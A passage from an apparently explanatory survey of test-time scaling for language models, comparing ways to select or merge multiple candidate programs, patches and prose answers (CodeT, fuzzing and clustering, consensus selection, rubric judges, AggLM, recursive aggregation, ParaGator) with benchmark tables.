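|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| Model judges its own candidates | 76.1 | 56.9 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| Symbolic comparison, no example filter | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| Symbolic comparison with example filter | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Coverage | 87.3 | 70.4 |

The full method beat CodeT, which scored programs on model-written tests, by more than three points on both sets. The whole lead came from the example filter, since symbolic comparison without it did slightly worse than CodeT. CodeT might gain as much from the same filter. On LiveCodeBench, removing the filter nearly doubled the number of cases in which most programs in the largest group were wrong, from 78 to 151.

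Symbolic comparison saves computation. On LiveCodeBench it took about 43 minutes of CPU time per model on average, while writing CodeT's tests took more than 11 hours on an H100. But the software handles only Python, and a time limit can leave two different programs in the same group.

Another way to find inputs is fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of its code. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fuzz one of 18 candidate programs for a minute and run all 18 on the resulting inputs. They define the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their results differ. They then use this distance to split the candidates into two clusters, and return the program in the larger cluster that is closest to the others in it.

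They compared this with two selectors that make extra model calls. None of the methods had access to supplied tests. The first selector has the model write tests and returns the program that agrees best on them. The second has the model write inputs on which candidates might differ. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved by three Qwen coding models and GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | GPT-4o-mini |
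|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 29.4 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| Vote using model-written tests | 37.5 | 50.8 | 45.5 | 46.6 |
| Comparison on model-written inputs | 35.6 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 47.7 |
| Fuzzing and clustering | 38.9 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 54.4 |

Clustering also came first with three smaller Qwen models and lost only with the 14B model, where the test-based vote beat it. Its large lead with GPT-4o-mini is less certain than it looks, because the same method scored only 46.4% when He and colleagues got their 18 candidates by rewording the prompt instead of repeating it.

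Most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. With GPT-4.1-nano, accuracy rose from 47.4% with one candidate to 51.9% with four and 54.4% with 18. With the 7B model, the whole clustering process took 47 minutes, compared with 2.7 hours for the vote using model-written tests.

### Partial agreement and unclear tasks

Exact grouping treats two programs that differ on one test in a hundred as unrelated. Menet and colleagues argue for counting partial agreement instead, because it is easier to estimate. Suppose two programs agree on 80% of all possible tests. In a sample of ten tests, they agree on about eight, so the sample gives a fair estimate of the 80%. But they agree on all ten only 11% of the time, so whether exact grouping puts them together depends heavily on which tests the model happened to write. Menet and colleagues prove that, with m sets of tests, partial agreement has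 a signal-to-noise ratio (the squared average of an estimate divided by its variance) at least m² times higher than exact grouping.

Both versions used ten programs and ten sets of model-written tests per task. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B on 143 tasks that use Qiskit, a quantum computing library. A randomly chosen program was correct 42.0% of the time.

| Rule | Exact version | Partial version |
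|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other programs | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| CodeT (agreement × tests passed) | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Tests passed, ignoring other programs | 48.5 | 54.1 |

The partial versions generally did better across three datasets and three models, though not for the vote in this table. Partial agreement can also weaken CodeT's protection against a wrong test. In the February example, D agrees with each correct program on two of the three tests, so it gets some credit from their votes. The partial version of CodeT would score D at 0.67 and A at 0.58, so it would return D.

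In Menet and colleagues' study, counting passed tests beat voting with every model and dataset. Clustering did succeed in He and colleagues' study, but that vote used different information. He and colleagues compared the programs' actual outputs, whereas Menet and colleagues recorded only whether a program passed each test, so two programs that failed in different ways looked the same.

An unclear task description limits any method that relies on model-written tests. Menet and colleagues measured this by letting a Qwen model revise its programs for ten rounds, using results from either the true tests or its own. Final accuracy was higher with the true tests, by 30.7 points on a hard set of tasks that use many software libraries and by 16.1 points on the Qiskit tasks. On puzzles whose descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs, the difference was almost zero. When the team added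 a description of the tests and some examples to the Qiskit tasks, the gain from ten rounds of revision with the model's own tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. Users who can write a few examples should therefore do so, both to clarify the task and to filter the candidates.

### Small models with several tries

Where good tests exist, repeated attempts can make up for a smaller model. Galanti and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model eight attempts per task, selected among them with supplied tests, and compared the results with one attempt per task by the 32-billion-parameter version. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python tasks, the small model scored 77.8% and the large one 77.9%. The small model scored 0.4 to 6.1 points higher on three other benchmarks.

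The smaller model also used less than a quarter of the larger model's memory and finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on the same Nvidia processor. When one person uses a model, the hardware spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and one load can serve several attempts at once. On MBPP+, eight parallel attempts took only 1.73 times as long as one. The advantage depends on the device and applies mainly when memory is limited, because someone who can run the larger model can also give it several attempts.

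The supplied tests were probably better than those most users would have. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries, the tests for selection and grading came from the same suite. The next table shows the results when the model writes its own tests and CodeT selects. The 7B model here is compressed.

| Benchmark | 7B, one try | 7B, 50 tries, model-written tests | 7B, 50 tries, supplied tests | 32B, one try |
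|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1 | 28.0 | 31.4 | 27.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3 | 53.5 | 67.9 | 56.6 |

Model-written tests captured most of the gain on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench but only a third of it on BigCodeBench. To find out why, Galanti and colleagues drew 500 candidates per task and calculated the best accuracy that any selection rule could reach from the test results alone. CodeT fell 4.3 to 7.7 points short of that limit, depending on the benchmark. The limit was 5.4 to 18.6 points below coverage, because some correct and wrong programs passed exactly the same tests. Better tests would therefore usually help more than a better selection rule. Neither would help on the 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks where none of the 500 candidates was correct.

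Stronger models also write weak tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers finite element code, which simulates physical systems by dividing them into small pieces. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the correct program and rejected every wrong one in a prepared set. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing the programs, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. The models ranked differently on the two skills, so the best model for writing candidates may not be the best for writing tests.

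### Patches for existing software

A fix to a large project is harder to check than a short function. The model receives a problem report and the project's code and produces a patch, a set of changes to particular lines. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies of this task. The systems it describes commonly filter the patches with tests, then choose among the remaining ones by voting or with a judge.

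One filter is a reproduction test, which is meant to trigger the reported fault. Agentless, an early repair system, prompts a model to write a test script and keeps the script only if it fails on the original code. A patch passes if the script runs successfully on the patched code. This check doesn't need the correct answer, but the script may fail on the original code for a reason unrelated to the report. Writing such tests is difficult, and current methods succeed on only 49% of the cases in one benchmark.

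Another filter uses regression tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken anything that worked before. Agentless records which of the project's tests pass on the original code and asks a model which of them relate to the change. It rejects any patch that fails one of the tests the model picked. A harmful patch can get through if the model leaves out a relevant test, and Agentless will reject a good patch if the model picks a test that a correct fix should fail.

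Agentless votes on the remaining patches by removing differences in formatting and returning a patch from the largest group of identical ones. Jiang and colleagues note that such a vote ignores what the patches do and favours whatever the model tends to write. A judge can compare each patch with the report, but it is limited by its understanding of the code. Some systems use both, removing poor patches by code review before the vote. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, samples ten patches for each problem, each paired with a test. It keeps the three patches that pass the most model-written tests, then has a model choose among them in a separate run.

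### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Tests check only the cases that someone thought to include. Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file. A patch that ignores every error while opening files stops the crash and passes the test for it, but also hides the warning for damaged files, which no test covers. Jiang and colleagues cite a study that found such differences by comparing how accepted patches and the developers' own fixes behaved. Other studies in their survey found accepted patches that had security flaws or violated a project's design rules. The tests that benchmarks use for grading have the same weakness, so reported success rates can be too high.

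An agent's own tests are especially weak evidence that its patch is correct. In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined one attempt by the model Kimi-K2-Instruct at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. In 440 of the attempts, the agent wrote tests, ran them and used the results to refine its patch. The final patch was still wrong in 157 of these (36%).

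Mao and colleagues therefore pool the tests from several attempts. An agent combines these tests, the project's existing tests and some new edge cases into one suite, and the system discards patches that pass too few of them. Several different models then each vote for one of the remaining patches, and the system selects the patch with the most votes. The full method raised the share of problems solved from 63.2% to 72.2% with Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 65.8% to 74.6% with GLM-4.6. It also changes how the agent searches for patches, so selection accounts for only part of these gains.

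### Agreement between patches

Exact matching is often too strict for patches, since two good fixes can differ in small ways. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) instead choose the patch that is most similar to the others on average. Their simplest measure of similarity divides the number of changed lines that two patches share by the number of distinct changed lines across the two.

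Chen and colleagues also compared patches using the model's internal workings. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers fed each finished patch back into the model and recorded which experts it used for the least predictable quarter of the tokens, which are more likely to reflect real choices than routine syntax. They counted two patches as similar if the model used the same experts for them.

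The test used four attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over six settings of the GPT-OSS models, a random patch solved 44.9% of problems, the patch chosen by shared lines solved 48.0%, and the patch chosen by shared experts solved 48.2%. Coverage was 60.9%, so both methods closed about a fifth of the gap between a random patch and coverage. With a Qwen model, the results were 41.7% for a random patch, 45.0% for shared lines and 45.2% for shared experts. Comparing lines does about as well as comparing experts, is simpler, and works with models whose internals aren't available.

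### Choosing each action instead of the finished attempt

A coding agent may take dozens of steps, and a bad early step can spoil everything after it. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) choose among possible actions at every step. One model proposes four or eight actions, a second model picks one from the list, and the system carries out only that action. This needs just one copy of the working environment, while choosing among finished attempts needs a separate copy for each, so it is practical for an agent that works on someone's own computer.

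Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. On these tasks, choosing among four proposals per step raised the success rate of K2-Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters, from 73.3% to 77.9%, but choosing among eight raised it only to 76.7%. The success rate of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and 55.2% with eight. Attempts took 40–50% fewer steps, partly because the selector avoided repeating failed commands and more often chose actions that edited or tested something.

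These gains took 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as a single attempt. The selectors were also stronger than the models they guided. One selector, Kimi-K3, solved about 88% of the tasks by itself in public tests with different agent software. Like Ma and Zhang's more accurate helpers, such a model is worth trying on its own first.

### Gains that developers report

AI companies sometimes publish two scores for a new model on the same coding benchmark, one for a single attempt and one that uses parallel attempts. *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), an article by Verdent, which sells a coding agent, cites Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 77.2% without parallel computation and 82.0% with it. The 4.8-point gain is hard to interpret because Verdent doesn't explain how many attempts Anthropic used or how it chose among them.

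Verdent reports 76.1% for its own agent with the same model and 81.2% for "pass@3". Pass@3 is coverage with three attempts, so the second score involves no selection and isn't comparable to Anthropic's second figure.

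## Choosing among open-ended responses

Requests for advice, summaries or stories have no reference answer to match. A program can check whether two pieces of code produce the same output, but it can't check in the same way whether two answers to "Should I buy a horse?" agree. Majority voting therefore has to measure agreement by similarity of meaning, and a verifier's score has to represent quality or people's preferences.

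### Returning the most central response

Consensus selection extends the majority vote to prose. A small model called an embedder turns each response into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A program then groups the vectors and returns the response closest on average to the others in the largest group. A simpler version skips the grouping and returns the response closest on average to all the others.

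*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) applies this idea to final answers. The method averages the answers' vectors and returns the answer whose vector is nearest to that average. Suppose three correct answers, each worded differently, have vectors at angles of 0°, 10° and 20°, and two identical wrong answers are both at 90°. Under exact matching, the wrong answer wins with two votes. The average vector points at about 41°, so Radial Consensus Score returns the correct answer at 20°.

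The table gives the percentage of questions that two small models answered correctly, using ten candidates for the vote and for the consensus score.

| Model and benchmark | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Radial Consensus Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA-Diamond | 20.9 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 65.0 | 52.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic | 89.0 | 78.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B, GPQA-Diamond | 23.0 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
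| Llama3.2-3B, GSM8K | 79.7 | 78.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B, arithmetic | 96.0 | 97.5 | 98.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that the gains are largest when correct answers differ in wording. In one physics question, six of ten answers were right, but they used different notation or ended with stray remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check". No two answers matched exactly, so the vote was a ten-way tie.

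For Qwen2.5-3B, however, the largest gain came on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers. The vote scored 12 points below greedy decoding there, which suggests stray text and malformed outputs had split or invalidated many votes. Better normalisation might recover much of that loss without an embedder. All the benchmarks have reference answers, so these results support the method for short answers in varied wording but are weak evidence for using it on advice or stories. When the team embedded whole solutions instead of final answers, accuracy fell because the shared text made the vectors hard to tell apart.

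### Little variety to choose from

In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested consensus selection on longer text, using 250 prompts in three tiers. The first had 120 open-ended prompts, including brainstorming and creative writing. The second had 80 prompts that call for an answer in prose, nearly all from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The third had 50 MATH problems.

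Three small instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests) wrote 64 candidates per prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded the selected prose from 1 to 10, and a program marked the mathematics. Each table cell gives the result for a single candidate, then for consensus selection, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Open-ended | Answers in prose | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.62 → 7.91 | 6.36 → 6.56 | 59% → 74% |
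| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.83 → 8.12 | 5.79 → 5.92 | 23% → 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.92 → 8.10 | 6.21 → 6.54 | 19% → 29% |

Consensus raised accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 29 points but added at most 0.30 points on open-ended text. These figures are slightly inflated because they use whichever number of candidates worked best. On a larger set of 200 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 8.5 points with 32 candidates. Asking the model to pick its own most consistent response was no more dependable. In one run with Qwen2.5-3B, this added 0.33 points on open-ended prompts with eight candidates and nothing with 64.

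Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the small gains to a lack of variety among the responses. For the typical open-ended prompt, 97% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses fell into one group. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" began with the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed.

Instruction tuning is the likely cause. Before tuning, the largest group held only 38% of the same model's responses, while all the responses from a tuned model with 7 billion parameters fell into one group on the typical prompt. This evidence is limited because the larger model answered only 20 prompts. The untuned model was also less capable, and its largest group held 75% of responses on another set of prompts.

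Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 made the responses more varied but also worse. A single response scored 0.81 points lower, and consensus selection recovered only about 0.17, so the selected response was still 0.64 points below a single response at temperature 1.0. Responses chosen by voting from the untuned model scored 6.20, also below the 7.75 for a single response from the tuned model.

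Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the samples are the limit, not the selection rule. Their evidence supports this for rules based on agreement, the main ones they tested. But an embedder can group two responses together even if only one mentions an important point, and Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that responses with a shared template count as similar even when their content differs. A scorer that checks for specific content might still find a better response within the group.

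### Better measures of agreement, and more models

A judge can measure agreement more carefully than an embedder. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had a judge grade each candidate using every other candidate in turn as a reference answer. They then selected the candidate with the best average grade. This approach is called minimum Bayes risk decoding and is common in machine translation.

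One study drew 30 candidates per prompt from each of five Llama models and used GPT-4o to compare the chosen responses with GPT-4's. Judge-based consensus, in which a judge model grades each candidate against the 29 others, raised the win rate by 3.6 points over greedy decoding. Best-of-N with the same judge raised it by 1.7 points, and consensus based on an embedder lowered it by 1.4. Judge-based consensus takes 870 judge calls per prompt, while best-of-N takes 30.

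Drawing candidates from several models adds variety but also brings in weaker responses. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calculate how good the selector must be for a mixed pool to beat the best model alone. Suppose the best model's responses average 7 out of 10, while responses in a mixed pool average 6 and the best response in each pool averages 8. To match the best model alone, the selector must achieve (7 − 6)/(8 − 6), or 50%, of the possible improvement over random choice. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 achieved only 21%, which would make the mixed pool in this example worse than the best model alone.

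The calculation assumes that repeated samples from one model are equally good. This was nearly true in the study's own experiment, where independent judges rated all 756 comparisons among three Claude Opus responses as ties. Across 42 tasks, the response a judge chose from a mixed team beat a single Opus response 81% of the time, while the one chosen from the Opus responses won 51% of the time. The 81% figure is probably too high, as discussed below.

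### Scores that stand for preference

A preference reward model is trained on pairs of responses, each labeled with the response that a person, or a language model standing in for a person, preferred. It can use the same pairwise loss as the outcome reward models described earlier. The difference between two scores then corresponds to the probability that a rater prefers the first response, not the probability that it is correct.

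If 70% of raters prefer a detailed reply and 30% prefer a brief one, training moves the two scores towards a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Best-of-N then returns the detailed reply every time, even to users who prefer the brief one. Selecting with a reward model can therefore suppress minority tastes, much as majority voting does with minority answers.

Reward models and judges also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four models used as judges and finds that three favoured longer responses, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. The paper warns that average agreement with human preferences can hide such differences and recommends choosing a judge partly by which biases are acceptable for the task.

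### Judging against a written rubric

A rubric replaces general taste with a list of criteria for a particular prompt. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the response warns that iron supplements can upset the stomach. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. The score is the total weight of the criteria that apply to the response, divided by the total of the positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and makes the mistake scores (5 − 2)/(5 + 3), or 0.375.

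In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rubric-based selection on 200 medical and 200 science questions. Two tuned models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, wrote up to 40 responses to each question. The selector, either GPT-OSS-20B or a Qwen model, read the rubric and gave each response one overall score from 0 to 100. A separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the selected response on each criterion.

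The selected response scored higher on average than a single response in all 32 combinations of model, selector, subject and number of candidates. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, while the average quality of the candidates hardly changed. So small tuned models can write responses that differ in useful ways, at least on questions with many specific points to cover. Merging responses is also worth considering, since each may include points that the others miss.

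The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where someone would have to write a good rubric for every prompt. The selectors also used the same rubric as the grader, so they chose responses by the criteria that determined the final grades. One selector came from the same model family as the grader, and no people graded the responses.

The study found that more accurate judgments aren't always more useful when the judge's scores serve as rewards in training. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings weren't consistently more accurate. They did produce fewer ties, so more of the responses provided a training signal.

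Fewer ties might also help best-of-N selection, but Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't compare the two formats on that task. Their selection test shows that a judge with a rubric can pick better responses, but not how much a more accurate judge would help.

### When the selector and the grader share tastes

Most studies of open-ended selection use another model to grade the selected responses, which can make the evaluation circular. Suppose quality and length vary independently and by the same amount, and both the selector and the grader score a response as the sum of the two. Half of the improvement in the grader's score then comes from extra length, by the earlier formula for the top-scoring candidate. A grader from another company inflates the result by the same amount if it scores quality and length the same way.

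Wu, Fernandes and colleagues' results suggest that a grader's treatment of length matters. Picking the longest of 30 responses lowered the win rate by 3.5 points on a benchmark that corrects for length, but lowered the score by only 0.04 points out of ten on one that doesn't. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the length correction may not explain the whole gap.

Maryanskyy and colleagues measured the effect of circular evaluation more directly by regrading their results with judges that had not taken part in selection. The reported win rates weakened by 53–67%, but the methods stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), so the circular evaluation had mainly exaggerated the differences between them.

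A gain on automatic metrics can disappear entirely when people grade the outputs. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used automatic metrics of translation quality to select from 128 translations by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. When they selected with the metric MetricX, its estimate of errors fell from 1.58 to 0.66. Scores on metrics from another family also improved, with one rising from 82.3 to 85.5.

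Human raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected by a single metric were generally rated no better than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics may favour fluent but inaccurate translations. Translations with the best average rank across several metrics did receive better ratings than those from greedy decoding.

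Separate automatic graders can therefore agree on an improvement that people don't see. The organisers of WMT, an annual translation competition, similarly warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic rankings may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. They said the official ranking would rely on human evaluation.

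Some selectors do better when people provide the scores. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 texts for each of two language pairs, with eight human-scored translations per text. Random choice would pick the best translation 12.5% of the time. The table shows how often automatic selectors picked it.

| Selector | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
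|---|---|---|
| Metrics that score one translation at a time | 14–18% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 18–22% | 36–37% |

The judges compared every pair in both orders. Their advantage in finding the best Chinese translation could be due to chance, but their full rankings were clearly closer to the human ones in both languages. The judges still usually missed the best translation. The candidates came from up to 18 systems, so they probably varied more than repeated samples from one model would.

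Checks against human grades can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Ahmed and Elafifi graded 100 responses without seeing GPT-4o-mini's grades. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with their average ranking, while their two individual rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. But they had chosen responses across the full range of quality, and large differences in quality make agreement easier, as they did in Landesberg's tests. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs that it had scored as ties, it was 94% accurate where the reference scores were far apart and 66% accurate where they were close.

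The most direct check is to have people compare selected responses with single, unselected ones without knowing which is which. Sixty wins for the selected responses in 100 comparisons are just about enough to rule out chance. A smaller improvement takes more comparisons to detect, about 400 if the true win rate is 55%.

### Typical or exceptional

For factual prose, the most typical response is often a reasonable choice, because an invented detail may appear in only one candidate, while the facts in the source are likely to appear in most. In *ModeX*, Choi and Li (2026) tested this idea on news summaries by grouping 16 candidates by shared words and phrases and returning the most central one.

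The summaries were graded with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Consensus raised the score from 33.0 to 34.3 for a Qwen model and from 34.0 to 35.8 for a Llama model. A reward model's choices scored 33.5 and 35.7. This evaluation is partly circular too, because both the consensus selector and ROUGE reward overlapping words. One selected summary dates the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago and the evolution of complex life to 4 billion years ago, which puts complex life first.

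Typical responses are also a poor guide when the model repeats a common misconception, as in the earlier tests of polling on factual questions. That may be one reason Ahmed and Elafifi found no reliable gain on the TruthfulQA tier.

The best opening for a story may be unlike all the others, and the best advice may raise a point that the other responses miss. Consensus selection tends to discard such responses. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that on questions where reasonable people differ, it removes the minority view and users aren't told that a choice was made.

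However, there is little evidence that consensus hurts creative work. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues found that creative writing was among the categories that gained the most from judge-based consensus. With those older models, avoiding a poor response may have mattered more than finding an exceptional one. None of these studies asked human readers to compare typical and unusual responses to the same creative prompts.

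Choosing an outlier also requires a scorer that can distinguish an original response from a merely odd one, and verifiers tend to make their worst errors on unusual candidates. When the user's taste is the standard, a system can avoid this problem by showing several distinct responses and letting the user choose.

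## Writing a new answer from the samples

An aggregator is a language model that reads a problem and several candidates, then writes its own solution. A selector returns one of the candidates, so it can't do better than coverage, but an aggregator might. Suppose one candidate sets up an equation correctly but makes a slip in solving it, while another starts from a wrong assumption but solves its equation by a sound method. An aggregator can combine the good steps into an answer that neither candidate gave. In most of the cases where the majority vote was wrong in Ma and Zhang's tests, none of the candidates was correct, so no selector could have returned a correct answer.

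An aggregator can also be wrong when most of the candidates are right, because it doesn't have to return the majority's answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used a small Qwen model to merge sets of eight solutions, without first training it for the task. It solved 63.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a majority vote over the same solutions solved 67.9%. They then trained the model to merge solutions and called the result AggLM.

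### Hard sets and easy sets

AggLM's training has five steps:

1. Qwen3-1.7B, the model that AggLM starts from, solves each of about 40,000 mathematics problems 128 times, and a program divides the solutions to each problem into 16 sets of eight.
2. The program labels a set "hard" if its most common answer is wrong and "easy" otherwise.
3. It keeps every hard set and adds half as many easy ones, for a total of 446,220 sets.
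4. The aggregator reads the problem and the eight solutions, with an instruction to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas, since any, all or none of the solutions may be right.
5. The aggregator writes eight answers for each set. Each answer earns 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

The mix of hard and easy sets made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT.

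| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained aggregator | 41.5 |
| 0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 46.5 |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0 |

If training included every easy set, an aggregator that copied the majority answer would earn the reward 73% of the time, so learning anything else would add little reward. Zhao and colleagues explain that with only hard sets, the aggregator seldom earns a reward and has little to learn from. It may also learn to reject every majority answer, because the most common answer in a hard set is never right. Including even a few easy sets avoided this, and results were similar anywhere between 5 and 50.

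The next table compares AggLM with selection from the same eight candidates. In the last two columns, the candidates come from a model almost five times AggLM's size.

| Method | 1.7B candidates, AIME 2025 | 1.7B candidates, HMMT 2025 | 8B candidates, AIME 2025 | 8B candidates, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 35.7 | 22.8 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| Majority vote | 45.9 | 26.7 | 78.7 | 56.4 |
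| Best-of-N, 72B reward model | 40.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| Untrained aggregator | 44.9 | 27.9 | 76.7 | 57.6 |
| AggLM | 50.0 | 32.1 | 79.7 | 60.7 |
| Coverage | 61.4 | 44.3 | 83.5 | 65.5 |

AggLM beat the majority vote on all four contests, by 2.8 to 5.4 points with the smaller model's candidates and by 0.8 to 8.4 points with the larger model's. Its lead was greatest when even the most common answer had few votes, which is when the correct answer is most likely to be in the minority. When most candidates agreed, AggLM and the vote did about equally well.

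Merging also took little compute. AggLM wrote 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per answer, compared with more than 10,000 for each candidate, so merging eight candidates added about a third as many tokens as generating one more. On three of the four contests, merging eight candidates beat a vote over 16. Training the original model to solve the same problems barely changed its accuracy, so the extra training data doesn't explain the gain.

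The comparison with reward models is less informative. A vote weighted by their scores did worse than a plain vote on all four contests in the table's two settings, whereas weighted votes elsewhere usually matched or beat the plain vote. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a hybrid with fitted weights, which would have been a stronger baseline.

### Merging again and again

A single merge can use only as many candidates as fit in the prompt. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets around this limit by repeating the merge. It starts with 16 solutions and draws 16 random subsets of four. The model writes an improved solution from each subset, and these 16 new solutions replace the old ones before the next round. After the last round, the system returns a solution at random or takes a vote.

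They tested the method, without extra training, on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Majority vote over 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| One solution, revised repeatedly | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
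| One merge of four solutions | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

The recursive method beat the vote by 4.9 points on AIME and 12.6 on HMMT. It lost slightly on SuperGPQA, where the fixed options suit voting. Each method used about 160 model calls, but the comparison slightly favours the recursive method because each merging call also has to read four full solutions. Its rounds must also run one after another, so a user waits longer for the answer.

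The method also worked with a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, raising its score from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about inferring a rule from a few examples. That score beat Gemini 3 Deep Think's at about a tenth of the cost. Google's service hides the model's full reasoning, so the method merged summaries instead.

Venkatraman and colleagues then trained the small model both to solve problems and to merge solutions. Half of the training prompts contained only a problem, and the other half added four candidate solutions to merge. This training improved recursive merging on four of five benchmarks, all except AIME. LiveCodeBench improved even though the training set had no programming problems. Ordinary training on problems alone made recursive merging worse on four of the five benchmarks than it was without training.

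### Training the solver to supply useful candidates

AggLM learns from solutions that a fixed model wrote in advance. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, point out that these may differ from the candidates an aggregator receives in use. They add that ordinary training pushes a solver towards one method, which leaves the aggregator with nearly identical solutions to merge. Their system, ParaGator, trains one model as both solver and aggregator at the same time, always on solutions from its current version, which is called on-policy training.

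The two roles have different rewards. A merged answer gets a reward if it is correct, as in AggLM. The solver's reward depends on whether groups of k attempts succeed, meaning that they contain at least one right attempt. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and k is 4. If two attempts are right, every group containing a right attempt succeeds, but only 71% of the groups containing a given wrong attempt do, so training favours the right attempts. If six are right, every group of four succeeds, so all the attempts get equal credit and training does not change the model, whereas ordinary training would keep pushing it towards the methods that already work.

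The table shows the percentage of problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved, averaged over four sets of competition problems. The model had no earlier training in solving problems on request.

| Training | Single attempt | After one merge | After three merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Solver only | 24.9 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Aggregator only, solutions written in advance | 19.7 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
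| Both roles, ordinary rewards | 24.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| ParaGator | 26.2 | 30.3 | 34.0 |

The untrained model got worse with each round of merging. ParaGator did best at every stage, and comparing it with the row above suggests that most of its advantage came from the group reward rather than from training both roles together.

ParaGator helped less with a version of the model that already followed instructions well. On three contests, merging the samples once scored 61.4% with ParaGator and 58.8% with solver-only training. On science problems whose answers are formulas, matrices and similar objects, ParaGator scored 58.1%, below the 58.7% from training both roles with ordinary rewards.

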